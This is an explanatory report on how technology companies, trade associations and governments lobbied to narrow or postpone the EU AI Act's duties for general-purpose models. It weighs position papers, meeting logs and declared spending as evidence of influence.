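# Industry campaigns to weaken or delay the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

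## What the Act asks of general-purpose models, and how influence on it can be shown

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their products. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including the big American developers. Since 2021, companies, trade associations and several governments have tried to narrow, soften or postpone these duties. How far they succeeded is disputed, and much of the documentary evidence comes from campaign groups critical of the industry.

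### How the Act became law

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the directly elected Parliament then examine the proposal and may amend it. According to the Council of the EU, they have up to three readings, and the proposal becomes law only if both agree on the same text. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that 86% of proposals passed at first reading from 2019 to 2024, and 89% in the previous five years.

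Trilogues account for much of that speed. These are closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law before the formal votes. The Belgian Foreign Ministry describes them as informal joint meetings, an optional step before the first reading. Influence is hard to trace at this stage because outsiders can read each institution's starting position and the agreed text, but can't tell from them who had a sentence removed.

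European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024), a library record of the law, gives the AI Act's dates up to publication, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of the later ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its negotiating position |
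| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce those duties |
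| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws*, a fierce debate over how to regulate these models threatened the talks at the last minute. Negotiators reached a deal after what the Council of the EU calls three-day "marathon" talks, and the ambassadors of the 27 governments later approved it unanimously.

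### Duties on every general-purpose model

In the Act's vocabulary the company that develops a model and places it on the market is its provider. Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the amendments of 2026, still has all four:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request;
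- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their work used;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these providers.

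Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no numerical threshold, so the European Commission set one in guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very few adaptations will. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base enforcement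 on them.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

A second tier covers the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. Under Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 51*), the law presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines.

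A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption that the model belongs in the tier. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the tier if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it. When technology makes the threshold out of date, the Commission must change it by a delegated act, a legal instrument that does not require reopening the law. A company that wants a higher threshold can therefore still make its case to the Commission long after the Act has passed.

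Providers in this tier have four further obligations. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. *Article 55* of the Act sets out these obligations, and the Commission's FAQ lists the same four. The copy of the Act cited here, at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk. Open-source models in this tier are not exempt from the obligations.

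### Fines and the code of practice

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. For a start-up with sales of €20 million, the maximum fine would in theory be three quarters of its revenue, though the article requires fines to be proportionate. Withholding documents or refusing access to a model is also an offence. In serious cases, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

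None of these powers existed during the first year of the duties, from August 2025 to August 2026. That gap was part of the Act from the start, so it was not a result of the 2025 campaign for delay. The AI Office spent the year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers held in reserve.

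Much of the detail is in a separate code of practice, published in July 2025 after several contested drafts. Signing is voluntary, and providers that sign can rely on the code to show compliance until a formal European standard exists. Those that don't sign have to use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. Under Article 56 (in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, assess whether the code covers the legal duties, and the Commission may give it general validity across the EU. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

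The code is legally optional but hard to ignore in practice, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. This makes its wording worth lobbying over. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. The code, which no parliament voted on, provides that detail.

### High-risk systems are a separate matter

The Act's best-known requirements apply to high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The classification depends on how the AI is used, whatever the underlying technology. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of CV-sorting software, which is useful for showing who has which obligations.

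Suppose a small company builds a CV-sorting tool on a large developer's model. The developer owes the duties described above. The small company is a downstream provider, and because its tool is high-risk, it needs a risk management system, logs, good-quality data and human oversight, among other things. The employer who uses the tool is a deployer, with lighter duties. The only link between the developer's duties and the small company's is the information that the developer must give the small company. If lobbying reduces that information, the small company has the same obligations but less information to help it meet them. Companies that make models and companies that build on them therefore do not always want the same thing from the Act, even when they sign the same letter.

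Many campaigns targeted both sets of rules, and reports of the Act being "delayed" are often unclear about which set is meant. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in mid-2026, delayed the main high-risk requirements by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. It did not change the enforcement start date for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in a client alert the day after enforcement began.

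### Who campaigned

The American companies named most often are Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which have lobbied both directly and through Brussels trade associations such as DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe. Two European start-ups, Mistral AI of Paris and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, lobbied their own governments. Large European manufacturers such as Airbus, most of which use AI models more than they develop them, joined the public calls for delay in 2025. The governments of France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for these models in late 2023, and the United States criticised the rules in 2025. These companies and governments gave overlapping reasons, saying that unclear or duplicated duties cost money, slow the release of products in Europe, and hurt young European firms more than rich American ones.

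Consumer and digital-rights organisations, authors and publishers concerned about copyright, and groups worried about catastrophic risk have also pushed in the other direction, and continue to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a November 2026 open letter in which three such groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, has obtained and published many of the documents on which accounts of the industry campaign rely. The group's hostility to that lobbying may have influenced which documents it chose to highlight, though it is no reason to doubt the documents themselves.

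### What would count as influence

Lobbying is legal and mostly unremarkable, and lawmakers need to hear from the people they regulate. It is easy to show that a company lobbied, but showing that it changed the law requires answers to four questions. Most published accounts contain answers to only two or three of them.

1. *What did the campaigner ask for?* Position papers, letters and leaked amendments can settle this, sometimes down to the wording. But a company may open with more than it expects to get, and what it says in public may differ from what it says in a minister's office.
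2. *Who got a hearing?* Meeting records and spending declarations give a picture of access. A hundred meetings suggest that officials were listening to one side more than another. They do not reveal what anyone said, or whether it persuaded.
3. *What changed in the text?* Comparing versions answers this fairly well, provided the comparison names its baseline. Against the Commission's proposal of 2021, which had no such chapter, the final Act is a clear tightening for general-purpose models. Measured from the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023, the answer is more mixed.
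4. *Would it have changed anyway?* This one is much the hardest. A government may have wanted the same thing for reasons of its own, or the original clause may simply have been unworkable.

The postponement of the high-risk rules shows why the fourth question matters. Companies asked for a delay and got one, but the Commission's questions and answers on the proposal attributed it to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. The standards were late, and companies had also given this as a reason for a delay. The sequence of events alone does not show whether the Commission acted because the standards were missing or because companies drew attention to them. The 2025 letters also asked for a pause on the general-purpose rules, but those dates did not change, so asking was not enough to secure a delay.

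Influence is also hard to show when officials leave a clause out of a first draft because they expect a fight over it, since there is no deleted text to find and perhaps no meeting to record. Tests of this kind will miss such cases, so they may understate influence in some places, while a loose reading of the same evidence may overstate it in others.

Weakening a rule reduces what it requires, or how many companies it covers, for as long as it stands, whereas delaying it postpones the same requirements, in principle until a known date. Delay can still matter a great deal in AI, because developers release new models every few months and a two-year pause would cover several generations of them. Delay can also lead to a weaker rule if opponents use the extra time to reopen the text. Enforcement needs to be tracked separately, since a duty can keep its wording and its date and still have little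 effect if the AI Office never goes beyond dialogue.

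## Position papers and other documents obtained from governments, 2021 to 2023

While the EU institutions were drafting the Act, companies sent position papers, letters and draft amendments to officials and national governments. Journalists and campaigners later obtained some of these through freedom-of-information requests. TIME magazine and Corporate Europe Observatory published most of the papers now public, which cover OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta far better than other companies.

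### Regulating uses instead of models

In 2021 and 2022 the companies mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Under this approach, a small company that built a CV-sorting tool would carry all the high-risk duties. The developer of the underlying model would have none, since other customers might use the same model for low-risk tasks such as writing recipes. Microsoft made this argument in its public response to the Commission's proposal, asking that the duty to monitor AI systems after sale fall "closest to its uses".

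The Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI in the law "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings quoted in Schyns (2023), *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory. So the companies began by defending the Commission's proposal as it stood. They grew more alarmed when France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and drafted its compromise texts, proposed rules for general-purpose systems. Governments discussed the French draft on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The draft would have required providers to check their own systems against a lighter version of the high-risk requirements.

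Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to providers. In a July 2022 paper, it added that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which took over the presidency from France, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent a paper making similar arguments. In September, ten trade associations led by the software lobby BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals.

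Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2023), later argued that if the law makes developers assess a model's risks without knowing its purpose, the assessment will be worse than one by somebody who knows it. In its example, one company uses a model to build a skin-cancer detector and another uses the same model to sort job applicants. The detector has to take skin colour into account, because it affects the risk of cancer, while the hiring tool must ignore it. A developer who doesn't know which product will be built can't say whether the model's sensitivity to skin colour is a strength or a defect. Bitkom still wanted developers to give their customers the documentation and instructions they need to comply.

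The example shows that a developer can't finish a risk assessment alone, but some risks can be assessed before a model goes into a product. Whether a model will help somebody make a chemical weapon depends little on whether a hospital or a recruiter licensed it. Biases that come from the training data are also hard for a small customer to find, let alone remove. A policy brief on the AI Now Institute's site, by researchers including Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, argued that general-purpose models carry serious risks and must not be exempt from the AI Act. More than 50 people and institutions signed it.

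Small companies were likely to take on any duties the developers avoided. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that big technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the BSA letter, and that the alliance had advised them not to because it saw no benefit for them. Another network, Allied for Startups, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it says it forms its positions with its members and that the rules would have covered "many European startups" too.

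### OpenAI's white paper and Altman's remark

In June 2022, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT, three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. One Commission source recalled that they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Three months later, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. TIME made it public alongside Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

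Critics most often quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not "by itself" a high-risk system. The accompanying request was for a conditional exemption, not a blanket one. A Council draft already exempted providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would penalise providers for studying misuse, since they would find reasons to expect it and lose an exemption that less diligent providers would keep. It proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps against misuse.

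That is a fair criticism of the clause, and the replacement would have suited OpenAI very well. The company believed it already met the conditions for the existing exemption, and it described its safeguards as "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told Perrigo the message was "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI made three other requests, and its record over all four is mixed:

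| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | What the next texts contained |
|---|---|
| Replace the "may be misused" clause | The Council kept the clause in December 2022 |
| Drop a draft clause in Parliament that made systems high-risk if their text could pass as human | Parliament's text of June 2023 did not include it |
| Let providers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment | The Council's definition of a "substantial modification" had no such exception |
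| Limit the high-risk uses in hiring and education to decisions that materially affect people, leaving out drafts of job adverts and exam questions | The Council left out systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, if they pose no significant risk |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" on the clause about human-like text, and Leufer thought a later exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The connection is less direct than this suggests, because in March 2023, half a year after the white paper, Parliament's two lead negotiators were still proposing to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. Conservative members objected that this would cover harmless activities. OpenAI may have helped persuade them, but they could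 have reached that view on their own. The June text was also only Parliament's opening position for the trilogues, so the clause could still have come back. OpenAI says it commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goals.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's objections more bluntly in public. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo 2023) reports that on 24 May 2023 he said OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE 2023). Two days after his remark, Altman announced that the company had "no plans to leave". He had also told Reuters that the draft would overregulate, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back" (DW 2023), a comment that drew less attention. Parliament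 still adopted its duties for foundation models three weeks later.

### The Council's deferral of December 2022

The national governments had settled their position some months earlier. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a general-purpose system that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only once the Commission had specified how they would apply. The Commission would do this in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts under the control of a committee of national governments and without a vote in Parliament. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force, and would first have to consult and assess the impact. It could also adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible. On the Act's eventual timetable,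 the deadline would have fallen in February 2026.

The exemption that OpenAI had criticised remained. A provider could avoid all these duties by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes, as long as it said so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

Schyns argued that the Council had decided to "kick the can down the road", to the benefit of the big technology companies. The companies did gain time, but the text included a section on general-purpose AI, which Microsoft had not wanted. The day before ministers adopted the text, the employers' federation BusinessEurope was still complaining that broad rules for these systems defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". The governments were also divided, with minutes from May 2022 showing that some welcomed the French rules while others wanted general-purpose AI left out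 of the law. A divided Council might well have postponed the question without any lobbying, although the companies were lobbying those same governments and may have deepened the split.

The deferral can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT. Ambassadors agreed the text on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### The papers that Sweden released

Parliament took the opposite course in June 2023 and set requirements for foundation models "directly in the legal text", according to a Council of the EU note comparing the two positions. Providers would have to identify and reduce risks, examine their training data for bias, evaluate models throughout their life and measure the models' energy use. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

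The companies then turned to the national governments, which would negotiate with Parliament in the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, from late 2023, is based on papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government and published in full.

Microsoft had changed its position since 2022. It now welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", because the Council's text would in its view have treated many low-risk systems as high-risk. It asked for changes to make the requirements "feasible". One was to remove the references to independent experts, which would have left the developer's own staff to judge the model. Another was to exempt foundation models that the developer had not placed on the market. That request had an ordinary legal reason, since the Act is largely a product-safety law and such laws usually apply once a product is on sale. The exemption would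 also have left a powerful model outside the Act for as long as its developer kept it in-house.

Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed the copyright disclosure duty. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta wrote that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Corporate Europe Observatory points out that all three were then facing copyright lawsuits, which gave them an interest in disclosing less. Bitkom made a more principled version of Meta's point, arguing that copyright already has its own EU directive, which lawmakers should amend if it proves inadequate.

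All three companies also objected to reporting on environmental impact, and Microsoft suggested reporting on "energy efficiency" instead. A developer's total energy consumption can rise even as each query becomes more efficient, if people make more queries. Microsoft and Google wanted to narrow the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Microsoft wanted to limit it to "image, audio and video" and Google to "deep fakes". Either version would have left out text written by chatbots.

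Meta sent the most detailed document, a 134-page table. Trilogue negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and a last one for the agreed text. Meta copied this format, used the last column for "Meta's suggestion", and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. An official could have pasted any of these suggestions straight into the working document. Few of the campaign groups on the other side could have afforded to produce anything comparable.

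### Microsoft, Google and the tiers of October 2023

In October the negotiators moved towards sorting models into tiers. The most demanding duties, possibly including regular checks by outside auditors, would apply to "very capable foundation models". A separate category, "general purpose AI systems at scale", would cover systems with very many users. The Spanish presidency set out this approach in a document it shared with the other governments on 17 October, Euractiv reported.

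Four days earlier, Microsoft had sent governments an "updated position" dated 13 October. In it, the company asked that the Act focus "only on the most capable category of models", which would leave less powerful models with no duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also cites emails, concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Microsoft was very probably following them closely. The negotiators had met on 2 and 3 October, according to a presidency note from the Council of the EU (2023), so a well-connected lobbyist could have learned of recent developments.

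Bitkom's paper, whose file name carries the same date, 13 October, also discusses informal papers that France, Germany and other governments had circulated in the Council. Google had already suggested singling out the strongest models in early September, when it asked governments to regulate "only the most capable foundation models", and then only in high-risk uses. The Microsoft paper is therefore good evidence that the company had privileged access to a closed negotiation, but weak evidence that it steered the negotiation.

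A few days later Google sent its own paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), in which it called for rejecting the tier for general-purpose systems at scale. For the most advanced models it proposed a code of practice, which the Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to define it by what models can do and leave the details to voluntary codes. Corporate Europe Observatory summarises the paper as a call to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. That is a different request, although Google's proposals still amount to opposing binding rules for those models.

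In much of the paper, Google argued against defining tiers by training compute. It wrote that two developers might use the same number of floating-point operations while only one checks its data and tests its model for safety. It added that better methods let smaller models match larger ones, so a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model. It considered counting users no better, because a system with few users can do great harm if those users run critical services. Google preferred testing what models do, which it compared to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how the factory builds them.

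The objections to a compute threshold are reasonable, and its defenders would accept most of them. They usually answer that compute is easy to measure before release, whereas performance tests were, as Google admitted, "still very nascent". The crash-test comparison also has a problem, because under Google's terms the manufacturer would run the test and keep the results. Google opposed mandatory outside testing before and after release, wanted regulators to have access to its systems only as a last resort, and preferred to disclose its testing methods without the results. It argued that qualified testers were scarce, that they might see the secrets of several competitors, and that published weaknesses could help attackers.

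### Gaps in the record

The final Act contains the compute threshold that Google argued against and a code of practice like the one it proposed. Google's paper does not show whether the company had any part in securing the code, or how close it came to keeping the threshold out. Position papers show what a company requested and when. To connect a request to a change in the law, researchers would also need records from officials, such as internal notes on why they accepted or refused a suggestion, and very few of these are public.

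The record also depends on which documents researchers requested. Schyns states that the report set out to identify lobbying by large American technology companies, so it naturally found a great deal of it. Publishers, consumer groups and European start-ups also wrote to officials, and requests for their letters would give a different picture of who was pressing for what. The companies have said little about their side. Google and Meta did not respond to questions for the report, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" them.

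The Commission and the Swedish government must answer freedom-of-information requests, but members of the European Parliament do not. Council diplomats had no duty to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and the French and Czech missions, which chaired the Council's work on the Act in 2022, did not reply when Schyns asked for comment. One parliamentary assistant said that good lobbyists go to the assistants because assistants "do the drafting". Parliament's rules did not require assistants to report those meetings.

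## Records of lobbying meetings and spending

Figures on lobbying come from the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations declare their spending and interests, and from the lists of meetings that Commission officials and members of the European Parliament publish. These records cover thousands of organisations, far more than the handful of companies whose papers campaigners obtained, but they give much less detail. An entry for a meeting usually gives a date, who met and a few words about the subject. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, compiled most of the totals for AI and the tech industry. Anyone can check the underlying entries, but the two groups decided what to count as an AI meeting or a tech company.

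### What the Register and the meeting logs cover

Registration is legally voluntary, but companies need it in practice because senior Commission officials may now meet only registered lobbyists. In *Who really has the EU's ear*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) found 17,269 organisations on the Register in April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and NGOs 27%.

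Companies and trade associations declare in the EU Transparency Register what they spent on lobbying the EU institutions in their most recent financial year, as a range such as €100,000 to €199,999. Since 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have declared their whole budget instead, so readers can't use the Register to compare campaign groups' total lobbying spending with the industry's.

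Nobody can fine a registrant for a false entry, and errors are common. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives the example of a biogas association that declared a lobbying budget below €100,000 but, in the same entry, payments of €156,000 to outside lobbyists. The campaign groups' 2025 complaint about suspicious entries led to changes worth €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of this was additions, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries, although the groups worry mainly about companies that declare too little. They now leave entries that look implausibly high out of their rankings, and they dropped 16 in 2026.

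More officials and politicians must publish their lobbying meetings now than during the negotiations on the Act. In 2023 the Commission required only commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general to do so, according to Transparency International EU's *Green Deal imbalance unveiled*. Members of Parliament had to publish their meetings only if they held particular roles in making a law, until Parliament extended the duty to all members in November 2023. In December 2024 the Commission extended its rule to more than 1,400 officials, who must also publish minutes. Parliament now requires assistants to publish their meetings too, but its members can still meet unregistered lobbyists.

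The Commission logged 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the previous five years, but this does not prove that lobbying increased. Kergueno attributes the higher count to the wider rules.

None of these EU rules apply to ministers and officials in national capitals, where governments decide their positions for the Council. Informal contact can also leave few records. In September 2021, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple helps fund, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner with Apple to discuss digital regulation. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, says in *Innovation or irrelevance*, its account of tech lobbying, that no notes of the conversation exist.

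### Meetings on AI in 2023

For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory used data from Parltrack, a project that collects the European Parliament's public records. On 12 October 2023 Parltrack copied 51,846 meeting entries, 12,924 of them from that year. The researchers selected entries that mentioned AI, in any language, in the title or the related-matters field. They sorted the visitors into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies, and left the category blank when they couldn't identify somebody. This method misses a meeting that was logged as "digital policy" even if AI came up, and it counts a meeting where AI was one of five subjects the same as a meeting about AI alone.

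The researchers counted 277 meetings held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, or 67%, up from 56% from 2019 to 2022. Civil society had about 10%, and the remaining quarter or so were with academics, public bodies and visitors whom the researchers could not classify.

In the same count, senior Commission officials logged 97 meetings on AI. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil society had 12 (12%), and academics had one. Google alone had ten, two fewer than all civil society organisations together.

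Industry accounted for 78% of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* lists 120 meetings for the full year, 93 with industry and 21 with civil society (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory had earlier put the industry share at 86%, but that figure covered only part of the year. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* presented it as the share for the year "so far".

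| Meetings on AI in 2023 | Total | Industry and trade associations | Civil society | Others or unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament, to 12 October | 277 | 185 (66.8%) | about 10% | about 23% |
| Senior Commission officials, part of the year | 97 | 84 (86.6%) | 12 (12.4%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Senior Commission officials, whole year | 120 | 93 (77.5%) | 21 (17.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |

If both counts categorised visitors in the same way, the later one added 23 meetings, nine with industry and nine with civil society. Either the Commission met a more even mix of groups late in the year, or officials had been slow to log some earlier meetings. The full-year figure is the better one to use, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups misstated it in a press release. They wrote that 78% of senior Commission officials had met industry, when the figure is the share of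 meetings that were with industry.

### Declared spending

The two groups have added up the digital industry's declared lobbying spending every two years since 2021. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, an increase of 56% since 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). TechCentral.ie (2025) reported that the latest count covers 733 registered organisations. The researchers used the lowest value of each declared range, according to the German news report *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, so the true total should be higher if the declarations are honest.

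A few organisations account for much of the lobbying spending. Ten of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and the association DigitalEurope, together declared €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier, according to Euronews (2025). SOMO puts the 2025 total for the five largest companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) at more than €35 million.

The 2026 figures cover only organisations that declare at least €1 million. Tech organisations in this group declared €73 million in May 2026, up from €67 million in the first such table, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025). The €73 million is not comparable with the €151 million figure, which includes hundreds of smaller spenders. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. In finance, 37 organisations declared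 a total of €66.75 million, compared with 23 organisations in tech.

Each company declares one sum for all its EU lobbying, so nobody outside these companies knows how much of the €151 million went on AI, let alone on the duties for general-purpose models. For the largest American firms, the sum also covers lobbying on the Digital Markets Act (which limits the power of dominant platforms), the Digital Services Act (which governs online content), data protection rules and permits for data centres. Microsoft told the Commission that faster permit procedures were a "strategic priority". Telefónica, another of the ten biggest spenders, is a telecoms company with many concerns of its own.

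The two totals probably also leave out much of the spending in 2023, when negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models. Registrants declare spending for their last financial year, so the 2023 total probably describes mostly 2022, and the 2025 total mostly 2024.

### Meetings on the code of practice and the AI Omnibus

In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI was the most common subject. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) names Amazon as the most frequent visitor to the Commission and Meta as the most frequent visitor to Parliament. The code of practice, then in its last months of drafting, often came up, but the totals cover all subjects and do not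 show how many meetings dealt with it. Model providers also took part in separate workshops on the code.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package that also covered data protection. Before that, it held five workshops that it called "reality checks". LobbyControl counts 138 attendees, of which 114 (83%) were companies and nine (7%) were civil society organisations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, which reproduces analysis by campaign groups, also reports 38 meetings between Meta and members of the European Parliament whom the groups class as far-right. The entries for several of these meetings named the omnibus.

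### From access to influence

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) called the French, German and Italian turnaround of late 2023 "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" and cited the 86% figure. But that figure covers the Commission's meetings, not those of the three national governments that changed position. By March 2024 the group had changed its account, writing that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". Neither EU count includes those companies' meetings with ministers in their home countries.

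Some of the imbalance in the logs arose because officials needed information from the companies that would have to carry out the duties. In 2023, a few of these companies knew far more than anyone else about how the largest models were trained and tested, so an official who wanted to know whether a documentation duty was workable had to ask them. Workshops on how existing rules work in practice also attract the firms that apply them.

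That explanation is incomplete. Businesses outnumber NGOs on the Register by less than two to one, but they had more than four times as many of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023. Universities also employ people who understand these models, yet academics had a single meeting in the part-year count. But business has most of the Commission's meetings on other subjects too. Companies and business associations had 69% of all meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025, according to figures from the news service Table.Media cited by LobbyControl. Their 78% share of AI meetings two years earlier was only nine percentage points higher.

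Contact also tends to follow decisions. Members of Parliament logged most AI meetings in March 2023, when their lead negotiators proposed obligations for general-purpose systems. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had adopted its position. Companies were reacting to rules they disliked, and Parliament adopted duties for foundation models despite 225 logged meetings, about two thirds of them presumably with business. Corporate Europe Observatory says, however, that Parliament had by then retreated from its earlier idea of treating such systems as high-risk in general, and attributes that retreat to the lobbying.

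Lobbyists may also spend much of their time with people who already agree with them. MEPs on the left meet more civil society groups and those on the right meet more companies, according to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*. Similarly, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money. SOMO argues that companies can fund analysts who already agree with them and make their view much more prominent, even if the money changes nobody's mind. Lobbyists could likewise make sympathetic politicians more useful to them by supplying ready-made arguments and amendments.

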